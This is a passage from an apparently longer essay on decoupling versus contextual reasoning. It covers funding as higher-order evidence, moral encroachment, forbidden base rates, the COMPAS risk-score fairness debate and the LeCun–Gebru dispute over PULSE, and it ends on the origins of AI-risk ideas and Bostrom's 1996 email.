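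The conjunction fallacy matters for forecasts about AI. A detailed story of how a system escapes human control can seem more likely than the claim that one will escape somehow, but adding detail can never make a claim more probable.

### Which context is relevant?

Davis (2019), in *Relevance Norms; Or, Gricean Implicature Queers the Decoupling/Contextualizing Binary*, uses Grice to argue that Chris Leong's distinction between decoupling and contextualising norms is misleading. On this view, almost everyone expects speakers to mention some context, but people disagree about which context is relevant. For example, if a guest asks where the washing machine is, and the host says "by the stairs" without adding that the machine is broken, even a committed decoupler will be annoyed.

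Davis returns to Leong's imaginary world, where blue-eyed people commit murder at twice the usual rate. A young woman tells her aunt that she is looking forward to a third date with a man who has beautiful blue eyes, and the aunt quotes the statistic. Davis guesses that the man's eye colour might raise the chance that he will murder her from one in a million to one in 500,000. The statistic is true but doesn't help the niece. It would be an obvious answer, though, if someone asked a documentary-maker why so many of the murderers in a film have blue eyes.

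Davis worries that a general duty to add context would let people derail any discussion they dislike. In the comments on *Relevance Norms*, Davis imagines two women from rival political coalitions, one with many green-eyed supporters and the other with many purple-eyed ones. Each objects to people repeating an unflattering statistic without a disclaimer only when it is about her own side's supporters, so the label "contextualiser" doesn't distinguish between them.

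One reader replied that contextualisers often care about the consequences of a statement rather than what the speaker implies. Listeners may stereotype blue-eyed people even if the speaker isn't suggesting that anyone should. A disclaimer might not prevent this, because it only corrects what the speaker seemed to mean. Davis answers that the side effects of a belief have no bearing on whether it is true. That is correct, but someone deciding what to broadcast to a million people also has to consider the effects.

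Davis also admits having no account of what makes a fact relevant. But the argument does suggest that when a critic brings up who funded a warning about AI, it is useful to ask what the funding is relevant to. It might affect how likely the warning is to be true, whether a newspaper should put it on the front page, or whether the people behind it should be writing the regulations. Someone can be right about one of these and wrong about another.

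### Who paid for the trial?

Funding can affect how confident you should be in a claim because it can provide higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how reliable your evidence, source or reasoning is. Levy (2019), in *Why No-Platforming is Sometimes a Justifiable Position*, gives two everyday examples. If you are very drunk, you should be less confident in your case for booking a flight to Las Vegas, even if it seems excellent. And if you calculate that you and a friend each owe £34 for dinner, but your friend, who is just as good at arithmetic, gets £36, you should check your sum. In both cases, you have learned that your reasoning could easily contain a mistake, even though you haven't found one.

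Levy argues that an invitation to speak at a university is higher-order evidence too, because it suggests that the speaker is competent and worth hearing. If the speaker's views are false, this evidence is misleading and hard to correct, because refuting the argument doesn't change the fact that the speaker was invited. The invitation becomes weaker evidence only if people learn something about how it came about, for instance that the speaker is related to the dean. Levy therefore thinks it can be appropriate to point out that a speaker takes money from the oil industry, though this doesn't answer the speaker's arguments.

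Brown applies this to decoupling. Suppose a clinical trial finds that a drug lowers people's risk of Alzheimer's disease, and you then learn that the manufacturer paid for the trial. Brown thinks it can be rational to become less confident in the results, though a strict decoupler might say that they are the same whoever paid.

A short calculation shows why. Suppose half of all drugs of this kind work. Independent trials give a favourable result for 80% of the drugs that work and 20% of those that don't. After a favourable result, the probability that the drug works is:

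(0.5 × 0.80) / (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.20) = 80%

Now suppose that manufacturers' trials give a favourable result for 85% of the drugs that work and 42% of those that don't, perhaps because the companies compare their drugs with weak alternatives. If the favourable result came from one of these trials, the probability is:

(0.5 × 0.85) / (0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.42) ≈ 67%

Learning that the manufacturer paid for the trial should therefore reduce your credence, or degree of belief, from 80% to 67%. It shouldn't take you back to 50%, because even a manufacturer's trial is more likely to favour a drug that works than one that doesn't.

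In this invented example, company trials are 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to favour the drug. That is the ratio in Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review of 75 papers comparing industry-sponsored research on drugs and medical devices with other research. We can't tell from the real ratio how much of the difference is due to bias. If companies mainly test drugs that are especially likely to work, their good results deserve less of a discount than in the example.

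The Petrie-Flom Center's *Clinical Research* (2012) describes an experiment by Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues, who found that doctors were less willing to believe and act on industry-funded trials, whatever their quality. This worried the researchers, who thought a trial's methods should matter more than its funding.

But checking a study's methods doesn't always reveal what has gone wrong. Cochrane found no difference between company studies and others on most of the standard checks for bias, and the company studies did better at blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who is getting the treatment. The company studies' results still favoured the sponsor more often.

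Knowing a motive doesn't tell you what it has distorted, either. In animal experiments on statins, drugs that lower cholesterol, 18 of 19 industry-sponsored studies concluded in favour of the drug, compared with 21 of 28 others. But the studies without industry money found larger benefits, according to *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies*. A critic who assumed that the companies had inflated their measurements would have looked for the distortion in the wrong place.

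Levy's conclusion about invitations is more doubtful than his account of higher-order evidence. Peters and Nottelmann (2021) point out in *Weighing the costs* that people tend to underestimate the arguments for views they find offensive, so they may be too confident that a speaker is wrong. They also cite an experiment in which 47 people discussed in groups how much compensation an injured person should get. A dissenter who seemed sincere led the others to think of more points on both sides than a devil's advocate who used the same script. Replying to a reader, Levy accepted that excluding people can also make them look like brave truth-tellers. That possibility should worry anyone who refuses to debate AI catastrophe for fear of making it respectable.

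### Rules of thumb and where they work

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer defends context more broadly. He argues that we should judge a way of thinking by how well it works in the environment where people use it, not only by whether it obeys the rules of logic or probability. He calls this ecological rationality.

For example, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein asked American and German students whether San Diego or San Antonio has more people. About two thirds of the Americans answered correctly, but all of the Germans did. Many of the Germans had heard only of San Diego, so they chose it. The Americans couldn't use this rule because they had heard of both cities. It was a good rule because large cities are in the news more often than small ones.

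Brown uses ecological rationality to defend people who respond differently to the same facts when they are worded differently. Psychologists often treat it as a bias if a patient's decision depends on whether a surgeon describes an operation by its likely benefits or its likely harms. But a surgeon who recommends an operation will probably emphasise the benefits, so the patient may reasonably take that emphasis as a recommendation.

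The way a problem presents numbers can also make it much easier. Samuels, Stich and Tremoulet (2012), in *Rethinking Rationality*, discuss a question that researchers put to staff and students at Harvard Medical School. One person in 1,000 has a disease, and a test wrongly gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. What is the chance that someone who tests positive has the disease? The right answer is about 2%, but only 18% of the group came close to it. The most common answer was 95%, which ignores how common the disease is (the base rate).

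The problem is easier if you count people. Out of 1,000 people, one has the disease and will presumably test positive. About 50 healthy people will also test positive, so roughly one positive result in 51 is correct. When Leda Cosmides and John Tooby presented the problem in this form to students at Stanford, 76% solved it. They argued that evolution has equipped people to reason about how often things happen, which our ancestors could observe, rather than about percentages.

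Keith Stanovich, whose experiments supply much of the case for decoupling, accepts that natural habits of thought usually work well but argues that modern societies keep creating situations in which they don't. Insurance policies, medical statistics and entrance exams require people to set aside cues they would normally use. Companies also exploit those cues. An advertiser can make a bad product so familiar that people buy it because they recognise the name. A habit that helped our ancestors have more children may also fail to help people today get what they want.

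Gigerenzer often recommends changing the environment. For example, he has spent years persuading doctors to describe risks as numbers of people instead of percentages. This works for a leaflet about cancer screening, but patients will still see many percentages that nobody has converted for them, so they also need some of the skills that Stanovich values.

Gigerenzer's case is stronger where nobody knows the probabilities. Victor DeMiguel and colleagues compared 14 mathematical methods of choosing investments with the rule of dividing the money equally. Across seven datasets, none consistently did better than the rule. The methods required too many estimates from too little data, and the errors in those estimates cancelled out the methods' theoretical advantages.

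Both sides of the AI dispute have rules of thumb that work in the settings where they learned them. Someone who has spent ten years testing commercial software, and repeatedly found that it did less than the seller promised, will sensibly discount grand claims about what AI can do. But that rule comes from products that disappointed, so it might fail badly with one that works as promised. The rationalist habit of taking an argument one premise at a time works well among people who want to find the mistake. It works less well with a lobbyist, who may offer only true premises and leave out the fact that matters.

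### Beliefs that could wrong someone

In 1995, the historian John Hope Franklin gave a dinner at the Cosmos Club in Washington the evening before he received the Presidential Medal of Freedom. A white woman at the club handed him her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. Franklin was Black, as were many of the people who worked there. He told her to ask one of the attendants, all of whom were in uniform.

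Suppose the woman had noticed, correctly, that nine out of ten Black men in the building were staff. The philosopher Rima Basu argues that a belief like hers can still wrong someone, even if she never acts on it. Basu and Mark Schroeder give another example. A recovering alcoholic goes to a reception and proudly refuses every drink, but another guest spills wine on his sleeve. His wife smells it when he gets home and concludes that he has been drinking. Her evidence is quite good, but he may feel that she owed him more than that.

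Moral encroachment is the view that a belief can require more evidence when being wrong would be morally worse. A similar point about actions is much less controversial. Let p be the probability that a belief is true, w how bad it would be to act on it if it is false, and m how bad it would be not to act on it if it is true. Acting is better on average when pm > (1 − p)w, or p > w/(w + m). If the two mistakes are equally bad, p needs to be above 50%. If acting wrongly is nine times as bad, p needs to be above 90%. Moral encroachment applies this idea to beliefs, so the woman at the club may need better evidence to believe that a man is an attendant than to believe that a door leads to the cloakroom.

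Georgi Gardiner defends evidentialism, the rival view that only evidence determines whether a belief is justified. Her example is someone who thinks that a woman at a firm is probably an administrative assistant, because most women there are. She argues that we can see what is morally wrong with such beliefs without changing the standard of evidence, but we have to look at the wider understanding they belong to. Perhaps this person assumes that the women couldn't do anything else, or never makes similar guesses about men.

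An evidentialist can also point out that the woman at the Cosmos Club ignored evidence. Franklin wasn't wearing a uniform, which should have outweighed any statistic about the staff. She needed to take in more of the context, not apply a higher standard of proof. Someone with no other information can be 90% confident that a man is an attendant and still ask politely whether he works there. The formula gives a reason to act carefully, but not obviously to change the 90%.

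The same formula supports a familiar argument in AI safety. If ignoring a real threat of catastrophe would be 99 times as bad as taking precautions for nothing, precautions are worth taking when the probability that the threat is real is above 1%. People who worry about racial stereotypes and people who worry about extinction both base how much evidence they require on the stakes. The first group demands more evidence and the second demands less because they are trying to avoid different mistakes.

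### Forbidden base rates

Some people refuse to use a statistic if it correlates with race. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), Philip Tetlock, Orie Kristel and colleagues told participants about an executive who was deciding whether to sell home insurance in six towns. Each year, fire or burglary damaged 10% of the houses in three of the towns and less than 1% in the other three. Only some participants also learned that 85% of the people in the high-risk towns were Black and 85% of those in the low-risk towns were white.

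The risk to the houses was the same in both versions. But when the figures coincided with race, participants strongly committed to racial equality were the least willing to use them and the angriest at an executive who did. In another experiment, participants learned of the racial pattern only after they had used the figures. The egalitarians then tried to reaffirm that they were fair-minded, for instance by showing more interest in supporting racial equality.

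Tetlock and colleagues concluded that people protect some values by treating certain thoughts as forbidden. But participants were judging what an insurer should do, so they may have believed the figures and still thought it unfair to charge Black homeowners more. American insurers and banks have a long record of refusing to serve Black neighbourhoods, which is a reason to be suspicious of a policy that would have the same effect.

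The philosopher Tamar Gendler used these experiments to describe a dilemma. In a society where race affects people's jobs, income and safety, people can either ignore the resulting base rates and lose information, or absorb them and have to work to control associations that come to mind when they shouldn't. Gendler concluded that even people who reject racism face this dilemma if they live in such a society.

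Katherine Puddifoot replies that ignoring a base rate can sometimes make people more accurate. A doctor who associates a group of patients with drug abuse may pay less attention when one of them describes a pain, and so miss a disease. Even if the statistic is correct, it would have led the doctor to overlook better evidence, the patient's own description. This doesn't remove Gendler's dilemma in every case, since an insurer setting a price for a whole town has no individual descriptions to consider.

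### Intelligence and one's own side

All these reasons for considering context are easy to abuse. People can look up who funded a study only when they dislike its conclusion, or treat base rates as relevant only when those rates support their politics. Psychologists call this tendency to favour evidence for one's own view "myside bias". Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak reviewed the research on it in 2013 and found that it has very little to do with intelligence.

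In one experiment, Stanovich and West told American students that a certain German car was eight times as likely as an ordinary family car to kill the people in another car in a crash. About 78% thought the United States should ban it. They told other students that the Ford Explorer, an American car, was just as dangerous, and asked whether Germany should ban it. Only about 51% said it should. Students with high SAT scores showed as much of this bias as the others.

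Stanovich and West had also found that students with higher SAT scores were better at rating arguments apart from their own opinions. But that task's instructions told students to set their opinions aside, and the students judging the cars had no such instructions. Apparently, intelligent people are better at setting their opinions aside when asked, but not much more likely to think of it themselves. But Peters and Nottelmann cite research by Charles Taber and Milton Lodge, who found that people with strong feelings about issues such as abortion gave higher ratings to arguments for their own side even when encouraged to be objective.

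Skill with numbers may even help people defend what they already believe. In a study of 1,111 people by Dan Kahan and colleagues, which Peters and Nottelmann also describe, participants who were good at mathematics were 45% more likely to solve a problem correctly when the right answer agreed with their politics than when it contradicted them. A meta-analysis of 51 studies, with more than 18,000 participants, found that liberals and conservatives were equally biased on average.

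Someone who can solve the Linda problem and has read widely about cognitive bias may therefore still be unfair to critics of AI safety. People who are good at noticing the influence of power and money may also miss it on their own side. A better check is to imagine the same evidence supporting the opposite conclusion. A rationalist who dismisses an essay about the origins of longtermism as a personal attack could ask whether they would accept a similar essay about the origins of their opponents' ideas. A critic who distrusts a forecast because an AI company paid for it could ask whether they would have mentioned the money if the forecast had been that AI would soon stall.

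## What does history add to an argument about an algorithm?

Base rates are especially hard to interpret when the institution that records them also helps produce them. Arrest figures, for example, depend on what the police do as well as on who commits crimes. US courts nevertheless use software to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and researchers usually check the estimates against later arrests. One such program, COMPAS, has been the main test case for arguments about biased algorithms since 2016.

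### One set of scores, two verdicts

COMPAS uses a questionnaire to give each defendant a risk score from 1 to 10. Reporters at the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, and checked which defendants police arrested again within two years. Their article, which began the dispute, compared two people arrested for petty theft. Brisha Borden, who is Black, had only juvenile misdemeanours on her record. She and a friend had taken a child's bicycle and scooter. COMPAS gave her an 8, and she did not reoffend. Vernon Prater, who is white, had previously committed two armed robberies. He got a 3 and went on to commit grand theft.

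Two cases prove little, so the reporters also counted. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* treats any score of 5 or more as a prediction that the defendant will reoffend, and compares the predictions with the arrests:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of those not arrested again who had scored 5 or more | 45% | 23% |
| Share of those arrested again who had scored 4 or less | 28% | 48% |
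| Share of those scoring 5 or more whom police arrested again | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the first two rows that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Its developer, Northpointe, relied on figures like those in the third row to reply that the program was fair, because a high score meant about the same thing whoever received it. ProPublica answered that things look very different to defendants, particularly those COMPAS wrongly classified as future criminals.

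The rows measure different things. A judge looking at a high score wants to know how often people with such scores are arrested again, while a defendant who won't be arrested again wants to know the chance of getting a high score anyway. Researchers writing in The Washington Post (2016) saw an ethical question beneath the technical one, namely what it means for an algorithm to be fair. By then the Wisconsin Supreme Court had cited the controversy in a ruling that allowed judges to use COMPAS in sentencing.

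ProPublica also made a mistake in preparing its data, which raised the apparent rate of reoffending from 36.2% to 45.1%, according to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019). Correcting the mistake changes the measured share of high-scoring defendants who reoffended, but it has little effect on the first two rows, which were the basis of the accusation.

### Why the tests conflict

Northpointe could not have passed both tests by adjusting its program a little. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that four quantities are tied together:

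FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, the share of a group who reoffend. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people rated high risk who reoffend. FNR, the false-negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the program rated low risk. FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom it rated high risk.

Imagine two groups of 1,000 people with base rates of 50% and 20%. In both groups, the program has a PPV of 0.7 and an FNR of 0.3:

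| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders rated high risk (70% of them) | 350 | 140 |
| Everyone rated high risk (70% of whom reoffend) | 500 | 200 |
| People rated high risk who don't reoffend | 150 | 60 |
| All people who don't reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False-positive rate | 150/500 = 30% | 60/800 = 7.5% |

A high score is equally reliable in both groups, and the program misses the same share of reoffenders in each. But someone who won't reoffend is four times as likely to get a high score in the first group as in the second.

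In Broward County, the recorded re-arrest rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Chouldechova calculated that if the program's false-positive rate for Black defendants were lowered to the white rate while high scores stayed equally reliable for both groups, it would miss about 70% of the Black defendants who were arrested again, instead of 28%. She suggests it may be better to let a high score mean slightly different things in different groups.

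Chouldechova also worked out how unequal error rates could affect sentences. Suppose judges give everyone rated high risk the longest sentence in a range and everyone else the shortest. Among people who don't reoffend, the average difference between the groups is the gap between the two sentences multiplied by the gap between the false-positive rates. If the sentences were a year apart, ProPublica's figures would mean that Black defendants who don't reoffend serve about two and a half months longer, on average, than white defendants who don't. Differences in age, sex, criminal record and seriousness of the charge don't fully explain the gap in false-positive rates. After adjusting for these, she found that among defendants who weren't arrested again, the odds of a high score were 1.72 times as great for Black defendants as for white ones.

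*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a related result for probabilities rather than yes-or-no ratings. It considers three conditions. First, if a program gives some people in a group a 30% risk, about 30% of them should reoffend. Second, people who reoffend should have the same average score in each group. Third, so should people who don't reoffend. A program can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or if the groups reoffend at the same rate. It can come close to meeting all three only if it is close to one of those cases. The theorem doesn't depend on where the scores come from, so it also applies to judges who estimate risk themselves.

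The base rates do not measure how often people commit crimes. That weakens the conclusion some readers drew from these theorems, that ProPublica had discovered a harmless consequence of arithmetic.

### What goes wrong if you ignore the police

Chouldechova had warned that researchers who study reoffending see only the people who get caught. According to the FBI figures she cites, American police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015.

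Suppose that 400 people out of 1,000 reoffend in each of two groups. The police patrol the first group's neighbourhoods more heavily, so they arrest 75% of its reoffenders and only 50% of the second group's. The records will show reoffending rates of 30% and 20%, although the true rate in both groups is 40%.

Someone who doesn't know how the police work will conclude that people in the first group are one and a half times as likely to reoffend. They will also approve of a program that gives the first group an average risk of 30% and the second 20%, because its scores match the arrest records exactly. They will misjudge the program's mistakes too, because 100 of the 700 people in the first group with no new arrest did reoffend, as did 200 of the 800 in the second. If the program rated any of these people high risk, those correct predictions will look like false alarms in the records.

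The theorems don't help this reader, because if the groups really reoffend at the same rate, one of the exceptions applies and unequal error rates are not inevitable.

Drug crime shows why this worry is realistic. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) cites surveys suggesting that white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs. Yet police are more than twice as likely to arrest Black Americans for drug crimes.

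The three researchers also modeled what would follow for COMPAS if white defendants in Broward County had really reoffended as often as Black defendants, and the police had missed the difference. For simplicity, they assumed that the police had made no false arrests and had caught every Black reoffender. In that case, about 12% of the white defendants would have reoffended without being caught.

The answer depends on how COMPAS had scored the hidden reoffenders, which nobody knows, but the model limits the possibilities. Applied to ProPublica's counts, its formulas put the true false-positive rate for white defendants between 5% and 29%, well below the 45% for Black defendants. The true false-negative rate for white defendants would be between 37% and 60%, above the 28% for Black defendants. For most ways COMPAS could have scored the hidden reoffenders, the gaps between the races are wider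 than ProPublica reported. So even if policing entirely explains the different arrest rates, correcting the records would not eliminate the racial gaps in COMPAS's error rates.

### Which way are the records wrong?

Knowing that the police have treated Black Americans unfairly isn't enough to determine how far to correct a particular set of records, or even in which direction. Many researchers prefer to test risk scores against arrests for violence, where officers have less discretion. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) examined about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Each involved one offender and one victim, both recorded as Black or white. Police made an arrest in 56% of cases with a white offender and 42% of those with a Black offender.

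Most of the difference came from where the crimes happened. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest, and 89% of the offenders were Black. In and around Nashville, 54% led to an arrest, and 57% of the offenders were Black. Within each area, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. But about half of Tennessee's cases with a Black offender came from Memphis, compared with 5% of those with a white offender, so the statewide arrest rates show a large racial gap.

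Fogliato and colleagues offer two historical explanations. Police departments may have put less effort into solving crimes with Black victims, or people in heavily policed Black neighbourhoods may have learned to distrust officers and so become less willing to help them find a suspect. The data can't show which explanation is right, and they omit unreported crimes. Some departments may also fail to record incidents that didn't lead to an arrest.

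These findings complicate any simple story about policing. The same history could produce too many arrests of Black people for drugs and too few arrests of people who attack them. If a program predicts violent crime across a whole state, its predictions might need the opposite correction from the one in the invented example. Within a single county there might be little to correct. The history of policing is a good reason to distrust the records, but someone who cites it still has to find out how it affected those records.

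People who agree on a correction can also still disagree about COMPAS. They may dispute whether false positives matter more than false negatives, or whether judges should jail anyone based on a prediction.

### Correcting the data and repairing the damage

History can also matter to these arguments when the records are accurate. Suppose 50% of one group and 20% of another really did reoffend, and much of the difference existed because governments and employers had long kept the first group out of good jobs and housing. Even with correct figures, you might think that a state that helped cause the difference shouldn't respond by jailing more of the people it had harmed.

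This is a claim about justice, and more accurate data can't establish or refute it. An opponent could accept all of the history and reply that future victims, many of them from the same group, need protection now, or that the government should make amends through schools and housing rather than bail decisions. Unlike moral encroachment, the claim doesn't depend on doubting any belief about the defendants.

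Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, discusses how Amazon used data on cost and efficiency in 2016 to choose the neighbourhoods where it would offer free same-day delivery. White residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live in these neighbourhoods. Narayanan thinks the choice was unjust, because segregation and unequal incomes had probably shaped the costs and Amazon's policy perpetuated that segregation and inequality. But he doesn't think this settles how large a gap is acceptable, how much of the country's past Amazon should have to remedy, or who should decide.

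In *Conservative AI and social inequality* (2020), the sociologist Mike Zajko calls a system "conservative" if it preserves the existing social order, even when its designers were trying to be neutral. Zajko wants more designers to build systems that disrupt inequality. Someone who thinks the existing order is mostly fair, or that programmers have no business changing it, will reject that goal even if they understand the data correctly.

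People who don't separate these two uses of history can easily misunderstand each other. A critic says a program ignores centuries of racism. An engineer adjusts the arrest figures and believes the problem is solved, but the critic wanted the program to help undo the damage and thinks the engineer has avoided the question. The critic can make the opposite mistake by treating past injustice as proof that a present figure is false.

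### Five abstraction traps

Engineers have a professional reason to leave history out. Computer science students learn early to describe a system by its inputs and outputs and to ignore everything else. This is a form of decoupling, and it lets programmers reuse code. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argue that this method fails for fairness, because fairness is a property of courts and workplaces, not of the software they use. They describe five traps that the method can lead to.

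The framing trap is leaving out part of the system that produces the result. A developer might guarantee that a risk score will keep racial differences in detention below some limit, but the guarantee is worthless if judges follow the score only some of the time. Narayanan describes research by Megan Stevenson that found something similar in Kentucky. When the state introduced risk scores, white defendants gained more than Black defendants because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed urban ones. Within the same county, Black and white defendants saw similar increases in release. Testing the scores alone could not have shown that judges would respond differently across counties.

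The portability trap is to assume that a tool that suits one setting will suit another. Even two courts in the same state may have different problems. Because the same method can predict who will repay a loan, do well in a job or commit a crime, it is tempting to reuse the same definition of fairness as well.

Designers fall into the formalism trap when they treat a formula as the whole meaning of fairness. They can't choose between ProPublica's test and Northpointe's by mathematics alone, because the choice depends on how much harm an error does. A false positive in a first screening of job applicants gives the employer an extra interview, while a false positive in court may keep somebody in jail. Some kinds of unfairness depend on the reason for a decision, which the outcome doesn't show. For example, an employer breaks the law by firing a woman because of her sex, but not by firing her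 for bad work.

The ripple effect trap means overlooking how a new tool changes the people around it. For example, a judge who used to think hard about each case may start deferring to the tool's score, because nobody will blame a judge who followed it.

The solutionism trap is forgetting that the best answer may not involve technology. If defendants miss their hearings because they forget the date or can't afford the bus, a reminder call or a bus ticket may do more good than predicting who will miss a hearing.

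Selbst and colleagues acknowledge a drawback to avoiding the traps, which is that the more a designer builds in about one particular court, the less useful the program will be anywhere else.

### "ML systems are biased when data is biased"

In June 2020, during worldwide protests against racism and police violence, two well-known AI researchers argued publicly about how much of this context matters. The argument concerned PULSE, a model from Duke University that turns a blurred photograph of a face into a sharp one. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, PULSE invents a new face that would match the blurred photograph if it were blurred too, rather than recovering the lost detail. When a Twitter user gave it a blurred picture of Barack Obama, it produced the face of a white man.

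Yann LeCun, then head of AI at Facebook, explained that machine-learning systems "are biased when data is biased". PULSE relied on a network trained mainly on photographs of white people. If its makers trained exactly the same system on photographs from Senegal, LeCun wrote, everyone would look African.

Timnit Gebru, who then co-led Google's ethical AI team, replied, "You can't just reduce harms to dataset bias." She asked LeCun to listen for once to people from marginalised communities, and pointed him to a tutorial she had just given with a colleague. VentureBeat's *A deep learning pioneer's teachable moment on AI bias* reports that she said in the tutorial that fairness "is about society as well" as data sets and mathematics.

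LeCun answered with a thread of 17 tweets, which The Gradient quotes in part. He denied that he had blamed data for everything and said he was talking about this particular model. He listed five causes of social bias in AI: the data, the features designers choose, the structure of the model, the goal it is trained to meet, and how people use it. He ended by asking for a "non-emotional and rational" discussion in which nobody assumed bad intent. Gebru replied that she had better things to do. LeCun said he was sad that she wouldn't discuss the substance.

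LeCun had a good case on the narrow question of whether unbalanced data was to blame. PULSE's creators blamed it too. *Image Resolution in Black and White* reports that when they trained PULSE on a more diverse set of faces, its accuracy with respect to race ranged from 79% to 90%. But LeCun's explanation didn't satisfy his critics, for several reasons.

El Mahdi El Mhamdi made the technical argument that a system trained on the entire American population would still make almost everyone look white if its goal was to minimise the average error. A system can keep that average low by serving the majority, so the mathematical goal matters as well as the photographs used for training. Another researcher pointed out that models can amplify a small bias in their data.

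The computer scientist Charles Isbell objected that this explanation took responsibility away from designers, who choose the data and decide when a model is ready to publish. Zajko similarly argues that blaming the data can place the source of the problem outside AI, making inequality somebody else's concern. Better data also wouldn't have made every use of PULSE safe. A version that always got race right would still invent faces, so police who used it to identify a suspect could end up looking for a person who doesn't exist.

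The tone of the exchange made things worse. The philosopher Shannon Vallor complained that LeCun had written 17 tweets without asking Gebru a single question, and had then told a Black woman scholar to control her emotions. LeCun said the thread was for all its readers, most of whom knew less about the subject than Gebru did. His supporters thought he had been patient with people determined to misunderstand him. He soon announced he was leaving Twitter, and Synced (2020) reported his complaint about "the linguistic codes of modern social justice".

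LeCun and Gebru may have disagreed less about the causes of bias than either supposed. His list of causes included how people use a system, which is a large part of what she meant by society. But he was explaining why one model had whitened one photograph, while she was objecting to an explanation that she and her colleagues had corrected many times. LeCun is a prominent sceptic about existential risk, so this wasn't a quarrel between AI safety and AI ethics. People in AI safety who ask for a calm discussion of the technical question can still get the same response for similar reasons.

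### Can an engineer act on these criticisms?

An engineer may reasonably ask what to do differently. A team can test whether its program keeps false-positive rates within two percentage points of each other, but it can't test whether the program takes "the history of policing into account" until somebody specifies which crimes, which records and how large a correction. UNICEF's *Common traps to avoid when building AI systems* turns the five traps into questions for developers, such as whether they can think of any unintended changes in behaviour. These are good questions, but a team could answer them all and still not know whether to release its product.

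Narayanan, who sympathises with the critics, concedes part of this. He thinks early research on fairness was too narrow, but that the structural criticism that followed paid less attention to how the systems work. That criticism was therefore mostly limited to blunt questions, such as whether to build a system at all. He considers these questions vital, but they don't help much with a system that a court has already bought.

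With some work, many of the criticisms can become requirements. A court can test a risk score together with the judges who will use it. A developer can report how the results would change if the police missed more crimes in one group than in another, as the reanalysis of COMPAS did. An agency can give people a way to correct errors in their records, and can compare the software with a cheaper solution before buying the software.

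Engineers can't work out from any of this how much inequality to accept. Software needs an explicit goal, and if nobody with authority chooses one, the programmers may pick whatever is convenient. Narayanan gives the example of organ transplants, where people disagree about whether to save as many lives as possible or to give some patients priority because they deserve it more. In his account, allocation algorithms have favoured the first aim, and this large change in medical ethics happened with little public debate.

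### Is "algorithmic fairness" a category error?

Narayanan was a leading researcher on algorithmic fairness before he became a critic of that research. Like Selbst and colleagues, he thinks it is a category error to ask whether an algorithm is fair, because only a whole system of decisions can be fair. He adds that the movement against biased algorithms made discrimination its main concern and so neglected other injustices.

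He asks readers to imagine that ProPublica had found no racial gap in COMPAS. The state would still be locking people up for crimes they hadn't committed yet, based on scores they might not be able to understand or challenge. Equal error rates don't show whether this is justified.

Hiring software is another example. Companies that sell it advertise that their products have passed audits for bias, but a program that is equally useless for every race could pass such an audit. As far as Narayanan knows, none of these companies has let outsiders check whether its products can identify good workers. When journalists tested one program that rates people from videos, it gave the same video a much higher score after they digitally added glasses or a bookshelf.

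The record of the fairness movement is better than this may suggest. Narayanan credits public scrutiny and legal pressure with several improvements. Amazon, for example, abandoned a job application sorting program that was biased against women. He admits that it is hard to test whether small reforms delay larger ones. ProPublica's simple comparison of error rates got people to pay attention to risk scores, which a subtle essay on preventive detention probably wouldn't have done.

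Narayanan wants democratic politics to settle how much disparity is acceptable, and thinks advocates should do more to change public opinion. Some of his former colleagues answer that marginalised people have already waited too long. They have a point, since a majority that doesn't suffer from a system may see little reason to change it. Narayanan replies that the public will fiercely resist a fairness rule it doesn't accept, however good the philosophical case for it.

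He doesn't want to give up on numbers. He cites a simulation by Jon Kleinberg and others in which software that predicted defendants' behaviour could have cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. Either change could also have reduced racial disparities. But the simulation doesn't show how much crime prevention would justify a night in jail. Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson tried to find out by asking people whether they would rather be the victim of a certain crime or spend a certain time in jail. Respondents dreaded even short periods in jail so much that, by Stevenson and Mayson's calculation, no existing risk score can identify people dangerous enough to detain. Other methods might give a different answer, but the result would apply to defendants of every race.

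## Does the origin of AI-risk ideas count against them?

Some critics of AI safety think we should distrust its central fear because of its origins, much as arrest records can mislead because of how the police produced them. They argue that the idea of superintelligent machines developed among people who ranked human beings by intelligence. Their argument reached a much larger audience in January 2023, when an old email by the philosopher Nick Bostrom became public.

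### An email from 1996

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) did much to spread the fear of uncontrollable AI. In 1996, when he was a 23-year-old student in London, he joined a discussion of offensive ways of speaking on the Extropians' mailing list. He wrote a crude sentence claiming that Black people are less intelligent than white people, and said that he liked the sentence and thought it was true. He explained that he meant a claim about average IQ, and that he didn't dislike Black people or think it fair to treat them badly. He complained that most people would hear only hatred, and illustrated this with a sentence containing a racial slur.

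The email was about decoupling, although nobody on the list would have used that word. Bostrom enjoyed repugnant statements that he thought were correct, and regretted that outsiders couldn't separate the statements from their associations.

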